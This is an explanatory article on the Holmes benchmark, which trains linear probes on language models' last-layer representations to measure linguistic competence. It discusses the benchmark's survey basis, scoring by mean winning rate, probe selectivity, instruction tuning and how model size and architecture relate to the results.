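# Leshem Choshen and the Holmes benchmark of language models' linguistic competence

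## What is Holmes, and how does it score a language model?

Holmes is a benchmark, a fixed set of tests, for what language models encode about English. A language model is a program that computes probabilities for sequences of words. Most current tests of these programs use written questions and answers, a format poorly suited to testing grammar because a wrong answer can have more than one cause. For example, a model that answers yes when asked whether "The keys to the cabinet is missing" is grammatical may lack the rule that a plural subject takes a plural verb, or it may encode the rule but have processed the question incorrectly. Holmes instead takes the numbers that a model computes internally for a piece of text and tests whether a small classifier can recover grammatical facts from them.

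*Holmes A Benchmark to Assess the Linguistic Competence of Language Models* sets out the method and applies it to 59 models. Andreas Waldis, of the Technical University of Darmstadt and the Lucerne University of Applied Sciences and Arts, is the first and corresponding author. His co-authors are Yotam Perlitz and Yufang Hou of IBM Research, Iryna Gurevych of Darmstadt, and Leshem Choshen, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab. The preprint went online on 29 April 2024 and reached its fourth version that October. *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* published the paper the same year. The project's website offers the evaluation code, a leaderboard and a tool for comparing results dataset by dataset.

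Choshen is listed third of five authors on the Holmes paper. The publication list in Choshen's *Curriculum Vitae* marks papers on which Choshen was a main author or supervisor, and Holmes has neither mark. *Efficient Benchmarking*, with Perlitz as first author, is marked as a paper Choshen supervised, and the Holmes team later used its method to build FlashHolmes, a version of the benchmark that needs less computation. Choshen completed a doctorate at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and became a postdoctoral researcher at MIT in 2023. In *Open-source language models*, a notice dated 31 December 2025, the Weizmann Institute announced that Choshen would join its Department of Computer Science and Applied Mathematics as a principal investigator in September 2026.

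### Competence and performance

The idea behind Holmes comes from linguistics. In 1916 Ferdinand de Saussure separated *langue*, a language as a shared system of words and rules, from *parole*, the use of that system. In 1965 Noam Chomsky drew a related distinction between linguistic competence, the unconscious knowledge of a language, and linguistic performance, the use of that language in actual utterances. For example, a tired speaker who loses track of a long sentence and gets the verb wrong has performed badly, but may still know how English verbs work.

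Waldis and colleagues apply Chomsky's terms to language models. They treat the text a model produces as its performance and study its representations to assess its competence. A representation is a vector (a list of numbers) that the model computes for a word, a span of words or a sentence while producing its output. If a word's vector reliably differs depending on whether the word is a noun or a verb, the model encodes that difference, whatever it writes when asked about it.

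It is debatable whether this captures competence in the full sense. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) defines competence more actively, as the ability to use one's knowledge of a language in producing and understanding utterances. It also notes that researchers have no generally accepted framework for studying competence in large language models. The difference matters because a classifier can show that a vector contains information about plural subjects, but not that the model uses that information to pick its next word. The scores are best treated as approximations of competence, which is how Waldis and colleagues describe them.

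The information a representation can contain also depends on how much of the text the model can read. An encoder, such as Google's BERT, reads the words on both sides of each word. A decoder, such as GPT-2 or Llama-2, reads only the words before it, which suits writing text from left to right. An encoder-decoder, such as T5, combines the two. In "The cucumber rolled off the table", an encoder can use "rolled" when it computes the vector for "cucumber", but the only other word a decoder can use is "The". Holmes can test all of these designs, as well as older ones. Its 59 models include GloVe, a 2014 method that gives every word one fixed vector regardless of context. GloVe cannot answer questions, but Holmes can test it because it produces vectors.

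This approach requires access to a model's internal numbers, so Waldis and colleagues tested only models whose weights are open to download. Testers can't use it on models that a company offers only through a chat window or a paid interface.

### The survey behind the benchmark

Probing, which means training a small classifier (a probe) on a model's representations, was an established technique by the time of Holmes. Waldis and colleagues wanted to know what a decade of probing had covered, so they started with 28,063 papers from the main language processing conferences and their workshops, dating from 2015 to August 2023.

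An automatic filter selected papers in which "probing" or "probe" appeared in the title, appeared in the abstract and at least five times in the body, or appeared at least ten times in the body. This left 493 papers. The researchers then checked these by hand and removed those that used the word in another sense, such as a paper on probing hash tables, a way of storing data. They also added older studies that the filter had missed because they used the term "diagnostic classifiers" instead. The final count was 274 studies.

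Together, these studies cover 289 distinct tasks and 161 models, but they overlap little. Researchers had tested BERT on 72% of the tasks but RoBERTa, a close relative, on only 42%. They had tested only three models on more than 20% of the tasks. They had tried part-of-speech tagging, the most popular task, on 23% of the models, and no other task on more than 20%. The studies almost entirely left out newer and larger models such as Llama-2 and Pythia, as well as models further trained to follow instructions.

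So a reader of this literature could learn a lot about BERT but very little about how two models compare. If one team probes model A for verb tense and another probes model B for negation, their results can't be used to rank the two models. The studies also seldom cited one another. The typical paper received roughly ten citations from elsewhere for every one from another probing study.

In their survey, Waldis and colleagues found that 74% of the studies trained classifiers on representations, while 20% had models fill in gaps in sentences. They cite the dominance of classifiers as a reason for building Holmes on them. But their search terms favoured work labelled as probing, and researchers who study grammar in models by other means do not always use that word. The 74% therefore describes the probing literature rather than all research on models' grammar. This does not affect the finding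 about patchy coverage.

### What the 208 datasets contain

Holmes addresses the gap by testing every model on the same 208 English datasets, which cover 66 linguistic phenomena. A phenomenon is a feature of language such as negation or agreement. Each dataset is a collection of texts labeled for one aspect of a phenomenon. Waldis and colleagues sort the phenomena into five types. The sentences in the table are illustrations and do not come from the datasets.

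| Type | Datasets | Subject | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morphology | 19 | The structure of words | Subject–verb agreement: accept "The dogs bark" and reject "The dogs barks" |
| Syntax | 75 | The structure of sentences | Part of speech: label "cucumber" as a noun |
| Semantics | 67 | The meaning of words | Semantic roles: in "Ann sold the car", label "Ann" as the one who acts |
| Reasoning | 19 | Logical deduction, negation, speculation | Negation: tell "It did not rain" from "It rained" |
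| Discourse | 28 | Context across a text | Next sentence: decide whether one sentence follows another |

Holmes classes morphology and syntax as formal phenomena, which involve grammatical rules and statistical patterns. It classes semantics, reasoning and discourse as functional phenomena, which involve interpreting what a text conveys. The grouping follows earlier work by Kyle Mahowald and colleagues.

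Most of the material in Holmes comes from thirty-three earlier works, which supplied the texts, the phenomena or both. Much of the team's labour went into converting them to one format. The largest case is BLiMP, a set of English sentence pairs, one acceptable and one not, that differ in a single grammatical point. Researchers usually use it to test which sentence of a pair a model assigns the higher probability. Waldis and colleagues split the pairs to make 67 datasets in which the classifier is given one sentence and must accept or reject it. They did something similar with a collection of fill-in-the-gap puzzles on topics such as comparing ages, filling each gap once with the right answer and again with the wrong ones, then labelling the results correct or incorrect.

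The five types overlap. Detecting the tense of a main clause could count as syntax, but Holmes classes it as semantics because the researchers who first built that test did. Subject-verb agreement is classed as morphology because it shows up in the form of a word, though finding the right subject in a long sentence takes syntax. Where a dataset's source offered a classification, Holmes keeps it. This is a reasonable way to avoid disputes, but a small difference between a model's syntax and semantics scores may partly reflect how the tests were classified.

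### From a word to a score

Waldis and colleagues illustrate the procedure with part-of-speech tagging and the word "cucumber". Each item in such a dataset has a text, the position of a word in it, and the correct label. For "cucumber" the label is NN, the standard tag for a singular noun.

The tester first freezes the model, so its internal settings don't change during the test. The tester then runs the text through the model and collects the vectors from the last layer, the final stage of computation before the output. Many models cut rare words into pieces and compute a vector for each piece. If "cucumber" is cut in two, the tester averages the two vectors, number by number, to get one vector for the word. For tasks about a phrase or a whole sentence, the tester averages over more words in the same way. For tasks about a pair of phrases or sentences, the tester joins the two vectors end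 to end.

The vector now goes to the probe. In Holmes the probe is linear, with no intermediate layers, and for a vector *h* it computes

$$\text{scores} = W h + b$$

where *W* is a table of weights with one row for each possible label and *b* is a list of constants. The label with the highest score is the probe's prediction. Training adjusts *W* and *b*, and nothing else, until the predictions match the correct labels as well as they can. The simplicity is deliberate. A large and flexible classifier might work out the grammar for itself from whatever traces it found in the vector, and its success would then say little about the model. A linear probe can only weigh the numbers and add them up, so it succeeds mainly where the model has already laid out the distinction in an accessible form.

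If a dataset comes with its own division into training and test material, Holmes keeps it. Otherwise the tester uses 70% of the items to train the probe, 10% to choose the best version from 20 passes through the training material, and the last 20% to score it. Training runs five times with different random seeds (the starting numbers for every random choice) so that a lucky start does not decide the result. For 59 models and 208 datasets, that means training 61,360 probes, which helps explain why its creators also wanted a version that needs less computation.

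For tasks with categories, Holmes uses macro F1, the plain average of the F1 values for all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. F1 combines precision and recall. For the label "noun", precision is the share of the probe's "noun" predictions that are right, and recall is the share of the real nouns that the probe labels as nouns. F1 is their harmonic mean, twice their product divided by their sum, and is high only when both are high. With 90 nouns and 10 verbs, a probe that always predicts "noun" is right in 90% of cases, but its F1 is 0.95 for nouns and 0 for verbs, so its macro F1 is only 0.47. Where the label is a quantity, Holmes uses the Pearson correlation between predicted and true values, which is 1 when the two rise and fall together along a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation.

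The most debatable step is using only the last layer. A model might encode parts of speech clearly in its middle layers but partly overwrite them by the last, which is used to predict the next word. Holmes would then give a low score to a model that does compute the distinction. Waldis and colleagues concede that the last layer captures only part of what goes on in a model, and say they chose it because of the study's scale. A low score therefore shows only that a linear probe found little in the last layer.

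### Ranking the models

Raw scores are hard to combine across datasets. On tasks with many labels, such as part-of-speech tagging, the average macro F1 lies around 0.3, and on easier yes-or-no tasks it runs from 0.6 to 0.9. A score of 0.5 is therefore good on some datasets and poor on others. For comparisons among models, Waldis and colleagues use the mean winning rate, which they take from Liang, Bommasani and colleagues' *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad benchmark better known as HELM. They describe it in words, as how often one model wins against others. As a formula, for model *i* among *m* models on *D* datasets, it comes to

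$$\text{mwr}(i) = \frac{100}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\big[\,s_d(i) > s_d(j)\,\big]$$

Here *s* is a model's score on dataset *d*, and the square bracket equals 1 if model *i* has the higher score and 0 otherwise. The full benchmark compares each model with 58 others on 208 datasets, which makes 12,064 comparisons per model.

In an invented example, three models score 0.90, 0.89 and 0.40 on one dataset, and 0.31, 0.35 and 0.30 on another. The first model beats both rivals on the first dataset and one of two on the second, so its win rate is 75%. The second model beats one rival on the first dataset and both on the second, so it also gets 75%. The third gets 0%, even though it trails the first model by only 0.01 on the second dataset.

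The mean winning rate measures how a model ranks against the other models tested, not how much linguistic knowledge it encodes. A rate of 50% does not mean that a model encodes half of English grammar, and a rise from 40% to 60% does not mean that it encodes 50% more. The rate also depends on which models are compared. A model that outscores 29 of 58 others on every dataset has a rate of 50%, but adding ten weaker models to the comparison raises its rate to 57%, even though its vectors are unchanged. The macro F1 shows how well a model encodes a phenomenon such as negation, regardless of how other models perform.

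The overall score is an average over datasets, so the five types of phenomena do not carry equal weight. Syntax and semantics supply 142 of the 208 datasets, about two thirds, while morphology and reasoning each supply under a tenth. Waldis and colleagues compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The tau with the overall ranking is 0.76 for reasoning and 0.74 for semantics, even though semantics has more than three times as many datasets. The reasoning and semantics rankings agree less with each other, at 0.58, so a model's overall rank is a poor substitute for its rank on the type of phenomenon a user cares about.

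## Does probing separate knowledge of language from instruction following?

Probing removes instruction following from the test, but the score doesn't necessarily measure linguistic knowledge. A probe learns from labelled examples, so it might learn the task on its own. A vector might also contain grammatical information that the model never uses. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a survey by Raphaël Millière, lists both as explanations that researchers must rule out before crediting a model with linguistic competence. Waldis and colleagues checked whether their probes were learning the tasks on their own, with fairly reassuring results, but did not test whether the models use the information the probes find.

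### Prompt wording and random seeds

Rephrasing a question can change a model's score on a prompted test, but not on Holmes, which doesn't use questions. Waldis and colleagues also report that Holmes scores are stable. Their standard deviation across the five random seeds averages 0.02, compared with 0.07 across paraphrases of a prompt in a 2024 study by Mizrahi and colleagues.

The comparison somewhat favors probing, because a new seed changes only the random choices made in training the probe, while a paraphrase changes the test itself. A closer counterpart to a paraphrase would be a different but equally reasonable way of probing, such as another learning rate or another way of combining word vectors, and Holmes keeps these fixed. The 0.02 therefore shows that the scores are repeatable, but not that they would stay similar if the probe were designed differently.

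### Can the probe learn the task by itself?

*Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes how a probe for grammatical category may succeed by identifying individual words. If "cucumber" is always a noun in the training data, for example, the probe could learn to link that word's vector to the noun label, even if the vector contained nothing about nouns in general.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to check how much a probe can simply memorise. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept that label wherever the word appeared, so that "cucumber" might always count as a verb. Because these labels are unrelated to grammar, a probe can only memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's score on the real task minus its score on this control task. On vectors from ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe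 labelled parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and the random labels with 71.2%, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one intermediate layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was barely more accurate on the real task but much better at memorising random labels, which supports Holmes's choice of linear probes.

Holmes computes selectivity from F1:

$$S = F_1(\text{true labels}) - F_1(\text{random labels})$$

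A probe that scores 0.80 with true labels and 0.45 with random ones has a selectivity of 0.35. The average selectivity in Holmes is 0.31, but to save computation, Waldis and colleagues calculated it only for models with 10 to 200 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger models usually produce longer vectors, which give a linear probe more weights and therefore more capacity to memorise labels. The average may therefore not hold for models with billions of parameters.

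Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that the check is also weaker for whole sentences than for words. A probe that has memorised a word's random label can use it again when the word recurs in the test. Because sentences seldom recur, memorising their labels rarely helps, and the control score stays near chance whatever the probe has learned. Selectivity then shows little more than that the probe beats guessing. In Holmes, this affects at least the 67 datasets from BLiMP and another 21 from a similar collection called Zorro, in all of which the probe has to judge a whole sentence.

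Waldis and colleagues also report compression, which they take from a 2020 paper by Elena Voita and Ivan Titov. Imagine sending a dataset's labels to someone who already has the vectors. If there are *K* possible labels and the sender treats them all as equally likely, each label costs log₂ *K* bits. A good probe shortens the message, because the sender needs few bits for labels that the probe predicts confidently and correctly. The measure also charges for the probe's complexity, so memorising does not come free. For *n* labels,

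$$I = \frac{n \log_2 K}{L}$$

where *L* is the minimum description length, the length of the shortest such message. A list of 1,000 yes-or-no labels takes 1,000 bits in the uniform code. If the vectors and the probe bring this down to 500 bits, compression is 2. The average in Holmes is 1.9, which corresponds to a message about 53% as long as the uniform one.

The uniform code is an easy baseline to beat when one label dominates. With 90% nouns and 10% verbs, a sender who knows only those proportions needs about 0.47 bits per label, which gives a compression of 2.1 without using any vectors. An average of 1.9 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the label proportions in each dataset.

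Holmes ranks models by their task scores rather than by selectivity. Waldis and colleagues justify this by showing that datasets with higher scores also have higher selectivity (Kendall's tau 0.65) and higher compression (0.64). But they averaged each dataset's results over the models, so the correlation does not show that ranking the models by selectivity would produce the same order. Hewitt and Liang found a case in which accuracy and selectivity rank two layers of a model in opposite orders. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but clearly less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

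Selectivity is itself disputable. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method that scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones, although other experiments in the same paper suggested it was the method least able to learn a task on its own. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. A vector that identifies the word also helps predict random labels, and that information comes from the model.

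Better evidence comes from testing a probe on material unlike its training material. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to tell 50,000 ordinary English sentences from copies corrupted by randomly inserting, deleting or shuffling words. On BLiMP and two other collections of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the probes told the two apart better than the models' own sentence probabilities did. The English-trained probes also worked on other languages. With Google's Gemma-2-9B, the probe scored an acceptable Swedish sentence above an unacceptable one in 83% of random pairings, compared with 66% for sentence probability.

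Shuffled English contains no Swedish grammar, so much of that success must come from the model. This is good support for linear probing as a method, but less direct support for Holmes's scores, because Wang and colleagues picked each model's best layer and Holmes always uses the last.

### Does the model use what the probe finds?

Belinkov's main objection is that researchers train the probe after the model, and nothing ties the probe's success to the model's own predictions. A vector may contain what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls "leftover" information, which an earlier step produced and no later step uses.

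Researchers can answer the objection by changing the vector and seeing whether the output changes. Rocchetti and Ferrara, in *Processing and Representation of Linguistic Properties in Large Language Models*, explain one way to do this, called iterative nullspace projection. The tester trains a linear probe to tell singular from plural, which yields a list of weights *θ*. The tester then removes from each vector *h* the part that lies along *θ*:

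$$h' = h - \frac{\theta \cdot h}{\lVert \theta \rVert^2}\,\theta$$

Now *θ* · *h′* is 0 for every word, so that probe can no longer tell singular from plural. The tester trains a new probe on the altered vectors, removes what it finds, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than guessing. If the model then makes more agreement errors, it was using the erased information. A variant shifts the vector instead of erasing part of it. For example, the tester blanks out "is" in "The cat that chased the dog is sleeping" and moves the vector for "cat" towards the plural. A model that relies on grammatical number should then favour "are" over "is".

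Belinkov reviews experiments of this kind, which have given mixed results. In 2018 Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a model's vectors for grammatical number, and the model improved on sentences that test agreement. In 2021 Elazar and colleagues erased information about parts of speech and other properties from BERT's vectors. They found that erasing a property that probes easily detect did not always harm BERT's word predictions much.

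*Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* notes that BERT's later layers could often recover a property that Elazar and colleagues had erased from earlier ones, probably because BERT also encoded the property in ways that a linear probe misses. If erasing a property has little effect on the output, it can therefore mean either that the model does not need the property or that the erasure was incomplete.

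Holmes includes no interventions, so its scores show only what information is available in the last layer. In a decoder, the only step left after that layer is to turn its vector into a score for each possible next word. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) shows that the information can remain after this step even when the model chooses the wrong word. Suppose a model chooses between A and B. It always gives A a score of 0, and it gives B a score of −2 when A is correct and −1 when B is correct. The model picks A every time, but the right answer can still be read from B's score.

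*What do your logits know?* (2026) cites 2025 work by Orgad and colleagues in which probes recovered the correct answer from models that had written a false one. Such findings justify examining a model's internals as well as its answers. They also mean that a model with a high Holmes score may still write ungrammatical sentences.

### Prompts and sentence probabilities

Waldis and colleagues compared probing with prompting on 40 open decoder models and 22 BLiMP datasets. They prompted the models using HELM's code, which presents each pair of sentences as a multiple-choice question. The two methods' rankings of the models were almost unrelated (Kendall's tau of 0.05), and most of the prompted results were below chance.

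The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. If most models score below chance, their order depends largely on noise and on how they handle multiple-choice questions, so hardly any other ranking would match it. The result does show that this prompt failed as a test of grammar for these models. HELM had avoided it for BLiMP and compared sentence probabilities instead.

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, argue for that third method. A tester can check whether the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". For whole sentences, the tester compares the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair like those in BLiMP. Hu and Levy compared this method with three styles of prompt on six models. The probabilities nearly always gave the best results, and prompts worked better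 when they showed both sentences together than when they asked about one at a time. Hu and Levy conclude that failing on a prompt does not prove that a model lacks a piece of grammar.

They also suggest looking for competence elsewhere, in the probabilities that a model gives to sentences, and treating its answers to prompts as performance. Roni Katzir, whom they cite, does not accept that the distinction applies to models. Katzir argues that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, because extra time or resources would not help it correct an error as they help a person.

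Sentence probabilities are part of the model's output, so if the grammatical sentence gets the higher probability, the difference has reached the output and Belinkov's objection to probes does not apply. Unlike probes, they also need no labelled training examples. But they depend on everything that makes a sentence likely, not just grammar. Wang and colleagues give the example of "The key to the cabinets are on the table", a common kind of error that may well be more likely than a correct sentence about a key too rusty to fit its keyhole. In their tests, probabilities were better than probes at separating plausible from implausible sentences and worse at separating grammatical from ungrammatical ones. Probabilities are also better suited to comparing pairs of sentences than to tasks such as labelling parts of speech, which make up much of Holmes.

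He, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, tested all three methods on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Probes scored highest, followed by sentence probabilities and then prompts. On syntax, probes scored 97% and prompts 56.1%. The comparison was not quite even, because each probe was trained on four fifths of the labelled sentences, while the prompts contained no worked examples. Hu and Levy, who also left out examples, acknowledge that including them might improve prompted scores.

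Holmes rankings correlate much better with rankings from prompted tests of other abilities. The OpenLLM leaderboard ranks open models on tests such as MMLU (exam questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics). Waldis and colleagues report that its rank correlations with Holmes, multiplied by 100, are 77.5 for reasoning, 65.3 for morphology, and between 54.7 and 58.0 for the other three types of linguistic phenomena. So models that encode these phenomena better do tend to answer better when the prompts work. However, larger models tend to do better on both benchmarks, which could produce much of the correlation even if, say, encoding negation has no direct link to solving a sum.

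The gap between probing and prompting should shrink as models get better at following instructions. He and colleagues found a smaller gap in chat models than in their base versions for grammatical form, but little difference for meaning. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) also attributes part of small models' failure to the extra work of answering a question about a sentence. The leading models of 2026 follow instructions far more reliably than the decoders in the Holmes comparison, so the below-chance results are a poor guide to them.

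### What instruction tuning does to the scores

Instruction tuning, which further trains a model to carry out written requests, might also change the model's representations. Waldis and colleagues compared 11 tuned models with their base models. The table gives the change in mean winning rate, in percent, for four of these models and the average for all 11.

| Model | Morphology | Syntax | Semantics | Reasoning | Discourse | Overall |
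|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-UL2, 20 billion parameters | +41 | +15 | +6 | +11 | −1 | +12 |
| Llama-2-Chat, 7 billion | −8 | +5 | −6 | −8 | −2 | −2 |
| Llama-2-Chat, 13 billion | +9 | +6 | 0 | +7 | +1 | +4 |
| Llama-2-Chat, 70 billion | +24 | +13 | +3 | +3 | +13 | +10 |
| Average of 11, as printed | +10 | +5 | −3 | +4 | −1 | +2 |
| Average of 11, recalculated | +11.9 | +4.6 | −3.3 | +3.1 | +0.4 | +2.2 |

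Three of the printed averages do not match the rows they summarise. The gain in morphology should be larger, the gain in reasoning should be smaller, and the small loss in discourse should be a small gain. Excluding FLAN-UL2, the top model in Holmes overall, lowers the average gain in morphology from 11.9 to 9.0.

Waldis and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves a model's imitation of language more than its understanding. The clear gains in morphology and the losses in semantics fit that conclusion, but reasoning, which they class as functional, also improves. Overall, five of the 11 models score lower after tuning. The authors suggest that instruction quality matters. Among the models built on the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, Vicuna gained 7% overall after training on about 125,000 instructions, while Tülu-2 lost 4% after training on about 330,000 of lower quality. However,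 two models are too few to separate the effect of quality from that of other differences between them.

He et al., by contrast, found no significant change in probe scores between base and chat models. The two results may be compatible, because He et al. compared the scores themselves, whereas a slight improvement in score can raise a model's winning rate considerably when many other models have nearly equal scores.

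The shifts are also relevant to contamination, the possibility that a model's training data included the test material. Waldis and colleagues expect that some of Holmes's texts were in the models' training data, and that developers used some of its tasks, such as recognising names, for instruction tuning. They argue that Holmes remains valid because instruction tuning trains a model's written answers and does not explicitly align its internal representations.

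The argument depends heavily on the word "explicitly". Tuning sets no target for the vectors, but it changes the weights that produce them, and the table shows changes large enough to reorder the models. Training on a labelled task is probably a bigger concern than exposure to the raw texts, since ordinary text seldom comes with grammatical labels. Training a model to pick out names may make them easier for a linear probe to find in its vectors, and its Holmes score would then partly reflect that training.

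Waldis and colleagues propose detecting contamination by studying whether tuning adds task-specific information to the representations. One direct test would compare a tuned model's gains on the Holmes datasets whose tasks appeared in its instruction data with its gains on the other datasets.

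## Do larger models know more about language?

Within a model family, larger models generally do better on Holmes. Design also matters, and small encoders outscore far larger decoders on some grammatical tasks. In later studies, size also helps on average, but larger models gain little on common English grammar, which small models already handle well.

The 59 models that Waldis and colleagues tested all date from 2023 or earlier, so their results describe an older generation of open models.

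### Grammar and meaning

Averaged over the 59 models, probes score higher on morphology and syntax than on semantics, reasoning and discourse. Waldis and colleagues suggest that this is because morphology and syntax often depend on neighbouring words. For example, "man" often follows "the", and a model can learn from such patterns that "man" is a noun. In discourse, the rhetorical relation between two distant passages depends on more complex patterns spread over more text.

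Part of the gap may come from the tests themselves, since models score higher on yes-or-no tasks than on tasks with many labels. All 19 morphology datasets are yes-or-no tasks, while some semantics and discourse tasks have many labels. However, some syntax tasks also have many labels, and models still score higher on syntax than on the functional types.

FLAN-UL2, an encoder-decoder, ranks first overall, but the leader changes from type to type across the five types. The discourse ranking is the least like the others, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.44.

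### Size within a family

Earlier probing research had found that larger models did better, but only among models of up to about 350 million parameters. To see whether the gains continue, Waldis and colleagues compared thirteen models from two families, the Pythia decoders, with up to 12 billion parameters, and the T5 encoder-decoders, with up to 11 billion. The mean winning rate rises from about 20% for the smallest Pythia model to 60% for the largest, and from about 40% to 70% for T5.

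Winning rates on morphology and syntax jump once Pythia passes 0.5 billion parameters and T5 passes 1 billion, and then improve slowly. Those on the functional types start higher and improve steadily. Small models are therefore further behind other models on morphology than on discourse, but this doesn't mean that they encode discourse better than morphology.

The jump may also be smaller than it looks, because a winning rate doesn't reflect the margin of each win. Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez (2025), in *Towards Fundamental Language Models*, give BLiMP scores based on sentence probabilities for 23 newer decoders. The Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters scores 81.8% and beats 10 of the other 22 models, which would be a winning rate of 45%. The 14-billion version scores only 1.4 points higher, at 83.2%, but beats all 22, which would be a winning rate of 100%.

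Differences in training data can't explain the rise within Pythia, because its developers trained every size on the same text. Vector length is harder to rule out as an explanation. *Everyone Was Right* (2026), a study of how models represent grammatical categories, reports that Pythia's vectors have 768 numbers at 160 million parameters, 1,024 at 410 million and 2,048 at 1.4 billion. Their length doubles between the last two sizes, which is roughly the range where morphology and syntax scores jump.

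Longer vectors give a linear probe more to work with. For a vector of *d* numbers, a probe with two labels has

$$2(d + 1)$$

adjustable numbers, which comes to 2,050 for the 410-million model and 4,098 for the 1.4-billion one. Barring special alignments, a linear probe can also fit any yes-or-no labelling of up to *d* + 1 vectors, even a random one. That limit rises from 1,025 examples to 2,049.

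Fitting the training examples doesn't guarantee success on the test examples, and a probe with more weights can memorise more noise. Longer vectors give a probe more weights, so they could raise or lower a Holmes score for reasons unrelated to what the model has learned. Researchers could test this by compressing all the vectors to the same length before training the probes, or by probing an untrained copy of each model, which has vectors of the same length but has learned nothing.

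### Encoders and decoders

Waldis and colleagues had no large encoders to test, so they compared five encoders with six decoders, each with at most 220 million parameters. The encoders had a mean winning rate of 52% and the decoders 21%, with the widest gaps in morphology and syntax.

These rates must include comparisons with models outside these eleven, because win rates among the eleven alone would average about 50%, and theirs average 35%. The small encoders therefore won about half their comparisons in a field that included models with billions of parameters.

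Part-of-speech tagging shows the same pattern. Waldis and colleagues measured accuracy on the 20 most common words in three tagging datasets. BERT and RoBERTa had a higher median accuracy than GPT-2, a decoder of similar size, and their accuracy varied less from word to word. Larger decoders did better than GPT-2, but even Llama-2 with 70 billion parameters was less accurate than BERT with 110 million. Longer vectors can't explain BERT's advantage, because Llama-2's vectors are more than ten times as long.

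The authors' explanation is that a decoder's vector for a word depends heavily on the word's position in the sentence. For example, "the" has no preceding context at the start of a sentence but has several words of context in the middle. The Holmes website describes the resulting vectors as unstable.

The missing context can matter for a word like "that", which points to a dog in "That dog barked" but introduces a clause in "That he left surprised us". A decoder computes the same vector for "That" in both sentences because nothing comes before it, so no probe could tell the two uses apart. An encoder also reads the words that follow.

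This explanation works less well for "the", which has the same tag almost everywhere. The choice of layer may matter more. A decoder's last layer is used to predict the next word, so at "the" it may mostly contain information about the noun or adjective to come. BERT learned by filling in blanked-out words, so its last layer at each position concerns the word there. Reading only the last layer may therefore favour encoders on tagging tasks.

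Evidence from other tasks makes this plausible. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several models on 32 tasks that involve classifying, clustering or reranking texts. In nearly every task, some middle layer beat the last one, by an average of 2% to 16% depending on the model. The representations also changed much more from layer to layer in Pythia than in BERT, which suggests that the choice of layer matters more for decoders.

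None of those tasks tests grammar directly. But *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reviews earlier probing studies of BERT and GPT-2 that located morphology mainly in the lower layers, syntax in the middle and semantics in the upper ones. If larger decoders follow the same pattern, a last-layer test would most understate their knowledge of morphology and syntax, the types on which decoders trail furthest. Researchers can adapt the Holmes code to other layers to check how much of the gap remains when each model is judged by its best layer.

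The encoders and decoders in Holmes also differ in their training data and methods. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, removed most of these differences by training five pairs of models, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The two models in a pair have the same size, vector length and training data. They differ only in whether they can read the words after a given word and in whether they learned by filling gaps or by predicting the next word.

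On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the encoder with 400 million parameters scored 91.3 and its matching decoder scored 88.2. The encoder with 150 million parameters also beat that decoder, with 89.2. The decoders did better on average at tasks that involve generating text. Weller and colleagues gave the decoders further encoder-style training on 50 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), but they didn't catch up with the encoders on MNLI.

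This is good evidence that the encoder advantage on classification doesn't come from better training data. It is less direct evidence about grammar, because Weller and colleagues trained the whole model on MNLI, not just a probe. Running Holmes on the same pairs of models, which are free to download, would test the claim about grammar.

### Later evidence on size

Most later studies of grammar and size compare sentence probabilities instead of training probes, so they measure something different from Holmes.

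The broadest overview is a review of 337 studies of syntax in language models by Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*. The studies' methods varied too much to combine all the results, so Graichen and colleagues compared BLiMP scores from 25 papers. The average score was 72%, where guessing gives 50%. Scores rose with model size and with the amount of training text.

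Encoders also tended to beat decoders of the same size, which supports the Holmes result using a method without probes. But all the models above 1 billion parameters in the reviewed papers were decoders, so the papers can't show whether encoders keep their advantage at larger sizes.

The review also found that models had median scores above 85% on agreement but below 75% on binding, which governs what a word such as "herself" can refer to, and on island effects, which limit how questions can be formed. Holmes groups binding and island effects with part-of-speech tagging under syntax, so its syntax score combines easy phenomena with hard ones.

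For newer decoders, size seems to matter less for grammar than for facts. Collado-Montañez and colleagues tested models from 135 million to 32 billion parameters. Scores for recalling facts rose about twice as steeply with the logarithm of model size as scores for linguistic competence. The linguistic score averages BLiMP with tests of word sense and sentence meaning. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, BLiMP rose only from 81.8% to 82.9%, while sentence meaning rose from 55.3% to 80.7%.

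Most of the linguistic gain in that family therefore comes from tasks such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. The researchers gave the models no worked examples, so part of the gain may come from understanding the task better. The BLiMP scores, which barely change with model size, are better evidence about grammar. They suggest that even the smallest of these models had learned most of what BLiMP tests.

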